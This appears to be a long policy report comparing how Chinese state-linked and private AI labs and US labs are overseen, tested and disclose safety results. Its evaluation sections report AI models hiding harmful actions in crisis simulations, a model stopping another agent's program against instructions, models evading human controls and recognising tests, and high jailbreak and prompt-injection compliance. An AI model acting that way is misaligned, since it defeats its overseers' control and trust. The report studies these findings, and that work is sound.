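State funding gives officials a source of control that they lack over most private companies. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission has registered 36 "new-type" research institutes, which have more freedom than traditional state institutes, and it evaluates their performance. The city gives long-term funding to those that take on strategic tasks, according to another commission report. Shanghai AI Lab's arrangements are probably similar.

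A city that pays for a lab could make safety tests a condition of its next budget. That would be a stronger check than filing in one respect, because it could cover models the lab never offers to the public. But the commission's reports highlight other achievements, including one institute's AI models for weather, life sciences and materials, and another's driver-assistance technology, developed with companies such as Huawei and Tencent. A director who wants the budget renewed therefore has more reason to build a powerful model than to delay one.

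Party committees can also intervene early. At a public university, the president works under the committee, which could stop a project without waiting for a regulator. A company's Party organisation usually has less formal power over management. Both are mainly concerned with political loyalty, appointments and discipline, and no AI rule requires them to check whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

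Ethics review adds little to the difference in oversight between state institutes and companies, because the same rules apply to both. A state institute's committee might be more careful than a start-up's, but the law doesn't require it to be.

The argument that state ownership weakens oversight also starts from state funding. Suppose a city has paid for a model and plans to present it at a conference in July, but in June the lab's researchers discover that the model is very good at planning cyberattacks. The director reports this to the officials who funded the model. They have already announced it, so a delay would embarrass everyone involved. If the lab cancels the public launch and uses the model internally, the Article 2 exemption means the lab doesn't have to file the model.

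A private company could use the same exemption and might face similar pressure from its investors, but its regulator wouldn't have paid for the model. The internet regulator, the CAC, doesn't own Shanghai AI Lab, so it could in principle be an independent check on the lab's public services. It is harder to know whether CAC officials question a prestigious state institute as thoroughly as they would a start-up, because the CAC publishes a list of accepted services but not the developers' answers or the concerns officials raised.

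State ownership therefore gives officials more opportunities to supervise a lab, but no clear duty to look for dangerous capabilities. The extra control could tighten or loosen oversight of a civilian institute, but it is much more likely to reduce outside scrutiny of a defence laboratory, because secrecy is part of the work.

### Bodies that build or promote AI and also test it

Shanghai AI Lab makes models and tests them. It sought researchers in large models and in "trustworthy AI" in its 2025 summer recruitment campaign, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent* (2025). The lab also worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences to develop PACEbench, a test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AI Safety in China describes it as more realistic than earlier tests because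 a model must navigate several connected machines with working defences.

Having the same lab build and test models has advantages. People who train models know where to look for weaknesses, and they have the computing power to run demanding tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also test what they build. But if the government treated the lab as its independent examiner, the lab would be judging its competitors' models as well as its own, and might choose tests on which its own did well.

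CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, does not compete with DeepSeek or Alibaba, but it has a different conflict of interest because its parent ministry wants Chinese AI companies to grow. It tests models, helps write national standards and works closely with the AI Industry Alliance, which organised a set of voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

Seventeen companies signed the commitments, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and iFlytek. According to Concordia AI, they promised to fund safety teams, test their models, let outsiders oversee more of their work, and research the risks of the most advanced AI. CAICT asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how their teams were organised and what data they used in tests. It also encouraged them to share how they evaluate risk, and cited the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples to follow. Companies face no penalty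 under the commitments for breaking them.

CAICT has been willing to embarrass Chinese developers by publishing poor safety results for coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. But those models were open, so CAICT didn't need the companies' permission, and other researchers could check its work. It would face a harder choice if it found a serious fault in a model that a company had shown it in confidence.

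Both organisations also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its founding members are:

- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Peking University and Tsinghua University
- BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under the industry ministry

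The association gives foreign governments and researchers a first point of contact, but it doesn't supervise its members. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it was not set up to test models itself. Some members do run tests, checking for anything from answers that damage China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of those tests is sometimes unclear.

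Its relationship with the government is also vague. The association's leaders say it has official support, which Singer and colleagues find credible. Its phone number and address are at Tsinghua. By using a network, the government avoided choosing one institution to lead on AI safety. That may have helped rival institutions cooperate, but it also means no single body is responsible if none of them tests a dangerous model.

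Members of the association can still do serious research. Shanghai's science commission praised the Qi Zhi Institute, led by the computer scientist Andrew Yao, for the driver-assistance work. Researchers from the institute and Tsinghua also ran 14,400 simulations in which AI agents faced crises such as wars and pandemics, and found that many models chose harmful actions and tried to hide them. An AI developer can publish unwelcome findings about AI in general, but it has a stronger incentive to keep quiet about its own unreleased model. The association has no evident power to make a member disclose such a model.

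The United States has a milder version of the same conflict. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, but the center does not build frontier models that compete with the ones it examines.

### The text of the National Intelligence Law

People who say that a Chinese company cannot refuse the state usually cite the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies, which include military intelligence, the police and state security bodies, demand that help.

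A military intelligence officer who wants a foreign user's conversations with DeepSeek's chatbot can demand the company's help under Article 14. With the right papers, the officer can also enter restricted premises, question staff and examine files under Article 16. If the need is urgent, Article 17 allows the agency to take over the company's buildings or communications equipment temporarily, but the agency must return them and pay for any loss.

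DeepSeek would have few formal ways to resist. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work risks a warning, up to 15 days' detention or prosecution. Article 19 bars officers from exceeding their powers or revealing business secrets, and Article 27 lets a company complain about abuses without retaliation. But the law does not give the company a hearing before an independent judge, and its complaint would go to authorities of the same state.

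The law does have limits. It does not define "intelligence", and its article on what agencies should collect covers foreign-linked threats to China's security. Jeremy Daum, an American specialist in Chinese law, argued in 2024 that Article 7 may not have been meant to make everyone gather information, and that the penalties apply only to obstruction. But he thought a company would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security services.

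The law also doesn't give officials a general power to direct research. If the same officer asked DeepSeek to train a model for guiding missiles, that would be hard to describe as intelligence work, so officials would have to rely on other laws, a contract or informal pressure.

American officials read Chinese security laws more broadly. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) told businesses that the 2015 National Security Law "mandates" that companies and citizens in China help all the security agencies, though it also told readers not to rely on its bulletin for legal analysis. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lin (2026) said that the distinction between commercial and military data often matters less in practice than in law, because officials can combine location records or health data with intelligence they already hold.

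The dispute over Article 7 can also distract from older powers. Murray Scot Tanner, a defence analyst, noted in Lawfare that the Counterespionage Law and the Cybersecurity Law already let officials enter premises, examine records and requisition equipment. A draft of the later Data Security Law required "strict approval procedures" before security agencies could consult a company's data. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data Security Law* described this as a possible step towards limiting Article 14. The final law kept the requirement, which may make requests for data more orderly, but the approval comes from within the government and companies still have to cooperate.

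### When companies resist

The public seldom learns when a Chinese company refuses an intelligence request, because Article 7 also requires secrecy. Disputes with regulators are better documented. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York although the CAC had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days, the regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later it fined the company about $1.2 billion for breaking data laws.

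AI companies have sometimes been able to bargain. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's for training after repeated technical failures. The company had a practical excuse, so the episode doesn't show that it could have refused a firm order. Companies can also influence rules before they are set, as DeepSeek and Alibaba could with the filing standard.

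Open-weight models may become a clearer test if Beijing goes ahead with the limits on foreign access that it was reportedly considering in July. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) cites policy analysts who said a rule change might be close because models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were catching up with the best in the world. Companies that depend on foreign developers would lose a lot and might persuade officials to soften the limits beforehand, but Didi's experience suggests that few would defy them once in force.

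This evidence suggests that private companies can negotiate with the Chinese state and sometimes get their way, but cannot reliably refuse when it insists, which is a narrower claim than critics often make. If DeepSeek published a safety policy, the policy would therefore bind its staff more reliably than it would bind the government. None of this shows that the state has made a particular developer hand over a model or weaken its safeguards.

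### The House chairs' report

In November 2026, two US House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released a report that treats Chinese open-weight models as a security risk regardless of who makes them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. The report warns of AI developers, "Increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing."

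The investigation began in April and examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, used Chinese models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), it focused on the models' origins, data and training, how companies acquired them, and whether their developers had copied American models without permission. It was not meant to compare safety checks at state institutes with those at private companies.

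The report does have evidence of ties beyond the state's power to compel developers. It says leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. It also quotes an instruction from China's cabinet to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". One annex concerns Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, and another is classified, so the public cannot weigh all the evidence.

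These ties could give Beijing influence over a developer, but the report also describes other dangers. In September, an American AI company found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as an American model. Five months earlier, the American model's developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. The committee says anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. It also cites public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model, with a Chinese open-source hacking tool, to break into South Korean banks.

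CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, separates two kinds of risk. The Chinese state might use an AI system directly, or the system might spread abroad and create security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". State ties matter a great deal to the first risk, but the second depends much more on what a model can do and how its developer releases it. For example, a criminal could also misuse an open-weight model from a fully independent company in Texas.

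The remedies mostly depend on where a model comes from. One of the 12 recommendations was to ban Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). A bill before Congress in September would also publicise the risks of Chinese open models and promote American ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

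A rule based on nationality is easy to apply, and it makes sense for a government department that fears hidden influence from Beijing. But it treats DeepSeek and a defence laboratory alike, and gives neither any reason to test more carefully. Customers would learn more about the safety of Chinese models from a systematic evaluation of them, which the report also recommends.

### American labs with government ties

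The leading American labs also work for their government. They have Pentagon contracts, OpenAI has installed a model at Los Alamos, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory, and Anthropic makes versions of Claude for classified networks. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Each company's board still chooses the company's leaders, and neither major political party has a committee inside these companies.

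A defence contract does not exempt a company's public models from California's safety law, SB 53. However, the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency. An agency could perhaps require secrecy about a model's use, which would give the company a reason to withhold something the law would otherwise make it report.

Both the United States and China have internal reviewers for military projects. Under a Pentagon directive, senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. This means the department reviews its own projects, the same conflict of interest that arises when a Chinese city both funds and supervises a lab. But Congress, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office can investigate from outside, and they publish many of their findings. They can also see classified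 work that journalists and foreign scientists cannot.

American companies cannot always refuse government demands for user data, either. In 2007 Yahoo challenged a secret order to hand over foreign users' communications. The government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and a secret appeals court ruled against the company in 2008. The government did not release most of the documents until 2014. At the time, outsiders could have learned little about whether Yahoo was protecting its users, and DeepSeek's customers may be in the same position now.

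The two countries differ when a company wants to resist the government in public. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using its products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and won an early ruling in California. An American lab can suffer serious consequences for refusing, but Anthropic could explain its reasons to the press and challenge the government in court. It is hard to imagine a Chinese lab opposing the People's Liberation Army in the same way.

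The gap in oversight between the two countries is narrower for military laboratories, because outsiders cannot inspect classified models in either. Americans have more ways to discover abuses afterwards, through Congress, the courts and the press. But a Chinese research partner considering work with a US weapons laboratory would still have to take most of the laboratory's safety claims on trust.

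### Who expects more of a state-linked lab

Under Chinese law, ownership makes little difference to what an AI developer must do. The clearest written exceptions concern the military. The published AI rules don't set a higher safety standard for the state's civilian institutes, so any argument that the government holds them to one has to rely on budgets and Party supervision.

Voluntary commitments apply more to companies than to state-linked labs. All 17 original signatories to the AI Industry Alliance's commitments were firms, so Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI did not promise through that scheme to fund a safety team or accept outside oversight. Perhaps the organisers thought that state institutes already had enough supervision, or wanted to reach the companies with the most users. Shanghai AI Lab still chooses to do a lot of safety research.

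Moolenaar and other American critics expect state-linked labs to be less trustworthy, and sometimes extend that suspicion to every Chinese developer. They have good reason to doubt that a lab could resist the security services, but much weaker reason to assume that a civilian state institute tests its models less carefully than a private Chinese company does. Some foreign safety researchers instead treat Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua as natural partners because experts there take catastrophic risks seriously.

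Some American laws place fewer requirements on AI work done by or for the government. New York's RAISE Act excludes government developers, and California's SB 53 lets a federal contract override part of the law. The legislators may have assumed that federal agencies would supervise such work themselves. If so, they trusted the government to oversee its own work, which is much the same trust that American critics reject when the Chinese state owns a lab.

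## What do developers disclose, and what do outside tests find?

Critics of Chinese AI labs often treat three claims as one: that a lab doesn't test its models for dangers, that it doesn't publish its results, and that its models are unsafe. Each claim needs different evidence. Anyone can check a lab's website to see what it has published. An outsider needs the lab's records or a witness to learn whether it also ran tests in private. Outsiders can often test whether a model is unsafe, even if the developer never did.

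How much a lab discloses doesn't always match how safe its models are. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concluded that DeepSeek's V3.2 model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but complained that it was unclear whether DeepSeek had tested it. OpenAI publishes long safety reports, yet agents running on its experimental models attacked Hugging Face in July.

Transformer was more worried about later models. At some point an open-weight model will be capable enough to do serious harm, and a developer that hasn't tested it will find out only after people have copied it. This has already happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate.

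### A count of Chinese releases

The best figures on the publication of safety test results come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It distinguished releases with no safety disclosure from those with published test results that it could match to a specific model.

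| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for the specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for the specific model, only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| The remainder | 13 | 1.5% |

The 13 remaining releases presumably came with some information about safety but no result that the researchers could match to the model.

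The nine companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. They have various ties to the state, but none is a government institute, so the count cannot show whether Shanghai AI Lab publishes more than a private company. It also provides no evidence about defence laboratories.

It also doesn't show that the companies skipped testing 813 models, since they may have tested them in private. Many probably did run some tests, because a company must assess a public chatbot before filing it with the Chinese regulator, which doesn't publish the results. But those tests mostly check for forbidden content. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, has said that the country's regulation of frontier AI doesn't require testers to attack models regularly and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting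 to the government", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that met the requirements may therefore not have tested, even in private, whether its model could help with a biological weapon.

The nine companies average about 95 releases each, which suggests that the count includes many small variants. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in eight sizes. If SemiAnalysis counted each size separately, a single missing safety report would count as eight failures. The count also goes back to 2021, when language models could do much less and few people expected a safety report. The share of companies that published a safety report for their most capable model in 2026 would be more informative.

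No one appears to have published a comparable count for American developers. The leading ones usually release a safety report with each major model, but not always. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing its model card, a document that describes a model and its tests. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 that April, and xAI launched Grok 4 in July without one and added it the following month. A count of every American variant since 2021 would also include many without reports. The American share is almost certainly higher than 3.6 percent, particularly since California began requiring reports from large developers in January 2026, but how much higher is unknown.

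Stanford's transparency index covers developers in both countries. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, for instance, found that DeepSeek did not make clear which training data it had itself collected from the web and which came from existing datasets. But the index grades whole companies, so a grade cannot show whether a company tested a particular model before launch.

### CAICT's anonymous grades

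CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank, has published some of the results that companies don't. In July 2025 it released safety grades for 15 coding models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek.

| CAICT's risk grade | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 models therefore posed a medium or high risk by CAICT's standards. The results don't show whether the three companies had found the same problems themselves.

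CAICT named the companies in that test, but most of the results in its November 2025 safety report are anonymous, according to ChinAI. In one of them, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at three times its usual rate when testers tried to provoke it. The model's users cannot protect themselves if they don't know which model it is. They also cannot tell how bad the result is without the original rate, since tripling could mean a rise from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60 percent.

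CAICT also publishes regular benchmark results but does not publicly say which company's model got which score, as ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reported in 2025. In late 2024, it tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images against attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In a later test of hallucination, all 15 models made things up more than 10 percent of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

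The anonymity probably helps CAICT persuade companies to take part. CAICT has also maintained its benchmark longer than others in China. By mid-2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University had not updated Flames, their test of how well models follow human values, since December 2023. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking group, had last updated its safety test in January 2024.

For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publish results afterwards. The programme covers coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms on which companies build models, and one test measures how much coding an AI does without human help. Certificates give companies a reason to take part, but a company that expects a bad grade can decide not to register, so the results may overstate how well the industry as a whole would do.

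### DeepSeek's risk policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing severe risks from its models. The summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation such as large-scale deception, and loss of control.

In each area, DeepSeek says it will test what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether available safeguards make the risk acceptable. It then puts the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other developers' models. The table is based on ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

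| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model is to a "red line", stricter safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an internal committee |
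| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and an analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red line |

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 out of 100 on a test of cyberattacks and the leading closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model would be L1 for cyberattacks if it scored 55, L2 if it scored 65, and L3 if it scored 85. The same model could be L1 for chemistry and L3 for cyberattacks, and the higher tier would determine how strictly DeepSeek treats the release.

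This method makes sense if the aim is to avoid adding to the danger, because a criminal gains little from a new model that is worse at hacking than one already available for download. But the limits rise whenever anyone releases a stronger model. If another company published an open-weight model that scored 78, DeepSeek could treat a model scoring 75 as L1, although a month earlier it would have been L2. Several companies could follow the same rule and still release very dangerous models one small step at a time. DeepSeek says it will also record each release's cumulative contribution to risk, which might catch this, but that assessment relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits.

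DeepSeek approves the release of a model's weights separately from its release on the company's website and API, which lets other companies' software use the model. On the website and API, DeepSeek can add guardrails, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those guardrails. DeepSeek therefore plans to test models without guardrails before releasing their weights, and could offer a model online without making it available to download.

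The committee that enforces the policy has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the people who test a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can delay the release, use a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

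DeepSeek, a private company, took some of its red lines from version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. No Chinese law required DeepSeek to do so. The framework, first published in July 2025, uses red lines for dangers that nobody should accept and yellow lines as early warnings.

DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) lists what the card must contain, including a statement that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, a summary of the test results and the reasons for releasing it. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, each future release should launch with a safety result for that specific model. But DeepSeek has not promised to publish the full analysis behind an L3 decision, so outsiders would have to trust it on the most dangerous models.

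### Comparison with OpenAI's framework

The table compares DeepSeek's policy with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one of the best-known American safety policies.

| | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, manipulation, loss of control | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, AI that improves itself |
| Levels | L1 to L3, by comparison with other models | "High" and "Critical", by descriptions of the harm a model could do |
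| Effect on releases | Extra conditions at L2, and a presumption against open weights at L3 | Adequate safeguards before the release of a High model |
| Effect on development | No tier stops training | Safeguards during development for a Critical model |
| Open weights | Separate approval | No separate levels |
| Internal review | Committee of staff | A group of staff advises, executives decide, and a board committee oversees them |
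| Publication | Model card with a summary of results and reasons for release | Reports on the tests and safeguards for frontier models |

DeepSeek's policy is more specific about open weights. OpenAI mostly keeps its models closed, but when it released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity to see what an attacker could do with the weights. DeepSeek's tests only remove the guardrails, so they are easier to pass than tests that also retrain the model.

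OpenAI's levels depend less on what competitors do. A model is rated High for cyberattacks if, for example, it could carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, whether or not another model can do the same. But competition can weaken OpenAI's policy too, because the company can relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones.

DeepSeek's and OpenAI's policies differ most on models used only inside the company. DeepSeek's release tiers cover its online services and open weights, so a model that only its own engineers use could go through neither check. OpenAI's framework also covers development, and in November 2026 the company said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). But the framework had not prevented July's attack on Hugging Face.

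Either company could change its policy or interpret it in its own favor. California can sue a large developer that breaks its published framework, but no Chinese rule requires DeepSeek to follow its policy.

### What outside testers found

DeepSeek commissioned an outside test of V4 Pro 0813, one of its most capable models, shortly before it published the policy. The model came out in August 2026. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares it with DeepSeek's April version, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

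Concordia ran 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measured what the models could do, 13 how they tended to behave, and seven how well their safeguards withstood attack. The testers had only black-box access, so they could not examine the model's internal workings.

The testers found that the DeepSeek model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas they tested. It could help someone find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than the human baselines on some biology tests, and might help a user fix problems in a laboratory experiment or interpret DNA sequences. These skills are useful to ordinary biologists and are only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

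The model's safeguards were much weaker than this suggests. Concordia used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, and adapted them when they failed. The model's safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest improvement for biology. A bank that downloads the model and runs it on its own computers would not get that protection unless it added its own guardrails.

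Under DeepSeek's new policy, this model would probably have been rated L1 in every area, because it was less capable than the best open-weight models. DeepSeek could then have released its weights after the usual assessment, without the committee's approval. The policy's strictest conditions depend on how capable a model is compared with its rivals, so a model with average abilities and weak safeguards could avoid them.

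DeepSeek paid Concordia for the test, and DeepSeek's policy uses a framework that Concordia helped write, which gives some reason to question Concordia's independence. However, they agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia also published results that embarrassed DeepSeek, which makes the report more credible.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, took no money from DeepSeek. In October it ran 34 evaluations of a smaller model, V4.1 Flash-1017, through the public API, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools. It still followed deceptive instructions during long tasks, and once stopped another AI agent's program to free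 up memory after testers had told it not to interfere. Both Fangcun and Concordia found that DeepSeek's models sometimes got around human controls, although guardrails or clearer instructions made this less common.

Both groups also warned that the models often seemed to recognise that they were in a test, which makes these results less reliable.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a much harsher assessment of older DeepSeek models in September 2025, comparing three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents running on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task.

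Those results show a large gap in safeguards between particular models, but they don't show that DeepSeek skipped testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes the Center, used them to warn against relying on foreign AI. That political interest is a reason to check the results, which anyone can do because the DeepSeek models are open.

American models have weak safeguards too. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that often tests them before release, reported in December 2025 that every system it tested had a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. But some systems were much harder to break than others. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took experts about 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier.

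In 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Lab assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models. They found that none had crossed the red lines in the lab's framework, although many had passed a yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* noted that the researchers' concerns and results resembled those of Western labs.

Models have become much more capable since then. Concordia AI also runs a project that regularly tests leading models. In August 2026, Concordia's *AI Safety in China* reported that the project's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

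## Would funding limits slow the targeted labs, and at what cost?

Many supporters of a funding ban expect it to slow the targeted Chinese lab, though it would not make the lab test its models more carefully or publish more about them. A ban would slow the lab only if the American partner supplies something the lab cannot get from published papers, its own budget or other partners, and if the ban actually cuts off that supply.

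In the invented case of the computer scientist who works on image recognition with two researchers at Zhejiang Lab, the researchers would lose her advice, her students' help and an early look at her results if funding limits ended the collaboration. They would keep their salaries and computers, and could still read everything she published. Whether they fell behind would depend on how good her advice was and how quickly they could find someone else to give it.

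### Money, papers and partners

Chinese labs seldom need American money. Zhejiang Lab received $1.25 billion from its provincial government in three years, and the $943.5 million in grants that Stoff and colleagues traced all went to the American side. About half of the European-Chinese AI papers that MERICS studied named a funder, and Chinese government programmes funded 60 percent of those. One national research programme supported 1,823 papers.

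China also does most of its AI research alone. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that more than 70 percent of China's AI papers had no foreign co-authors and less than 12 percent had an American one. Chinese research has become stronger since then. In 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

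A funding ban is unlikely to slow Chinese AI research much overall, but it could hurt a particular group that relied on one American expert.

That group could look for a new partner in Europe. The yearly number of joint European-Chinese AI papers more than doubled between 2017 and 2021. MERICS counted 36,951 of these papers from 2017 to 2022. British researchers took part in about 47 percent of them, and researchers at the Technical University of Munich took part in 1,348. China also has partners elsewhere. According to the Quincy Institute, Chinese officials reported more than 70 joint laboratories by 2025 under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme. Some of these may not be able to replace a leading American university.

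American partnerships are still the largest. MERICS cites a database with 64,325 joint US-Chinese AI papers from 2010 to 2021, nearly three times as many as Americans wrote with British colleagues. These counts are four or five years old. They also overstate China's reliance on foreign researchers, because around 80 percent of Chinese AI papers in 2020 appeared only in Chinese-language journals, which MERICS left out.

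The value of working together is harder to measure. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) compares how often other scientists cite Chinese papers, adjusting for field and year. Between 2018 and 2022, papers with a foreign co-author received 1.72 to 1.86 times the world average number of citations. Papers without one rose from 0.85 times the average in 2018 to about 1.01 by 2025. But the best Chinese scientists probably attract foreign partners most easily, so collaboration may not be why their papers are cited more. American pressure on these partnerships since 2018 provides a better test.

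### The China Initiative and the NIH investigations

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018. Under it, the department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2023). The most common accusation against academics was failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions on grant applications. Police arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

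The US Department of Justice ended the China Initiative in February 2022. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) wrote that investigators had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China early. Thorp edits the *Science* journals, whose readers include many of the affected scientists.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, started its own investigations a few months before the China Initiative. In August 2018 its director wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the investigations had included at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90 percent of the cases involved China. A later NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that Asian researchers "may feel targeted and alienated", according to *Pandora's Box*.

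Neither programme banned joint research, but both made it riskier. Three teams have since tried to measure the effects. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) covers American life scientists. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers American scientists and engineers more generally. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) covers researchers in China.

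All three used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups changed over the same period. Recent papers have had less time to collect citations, so everyone's count falls towards the end of such a study. Suppose scientists with Chinese partners went from 100 citations a year to 45, while a comparison group went from 50 to 25. Because the comparison group's count halved, the researchers would expect the first group's count to fall to 50 without the policy. They would attribute the 10 percent difference between 50 and 45 to the policy.

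| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Period | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists who had published with someone in China | 78,086 who had published only with other foreigners | 2015–2018 and 2019–2021 | 2% fewer papers and about 10% fewer citations |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese colleagues | 13,685 similar scientists with other foreign partners | Before and after 2019 | 17.5% less federal funding a year |
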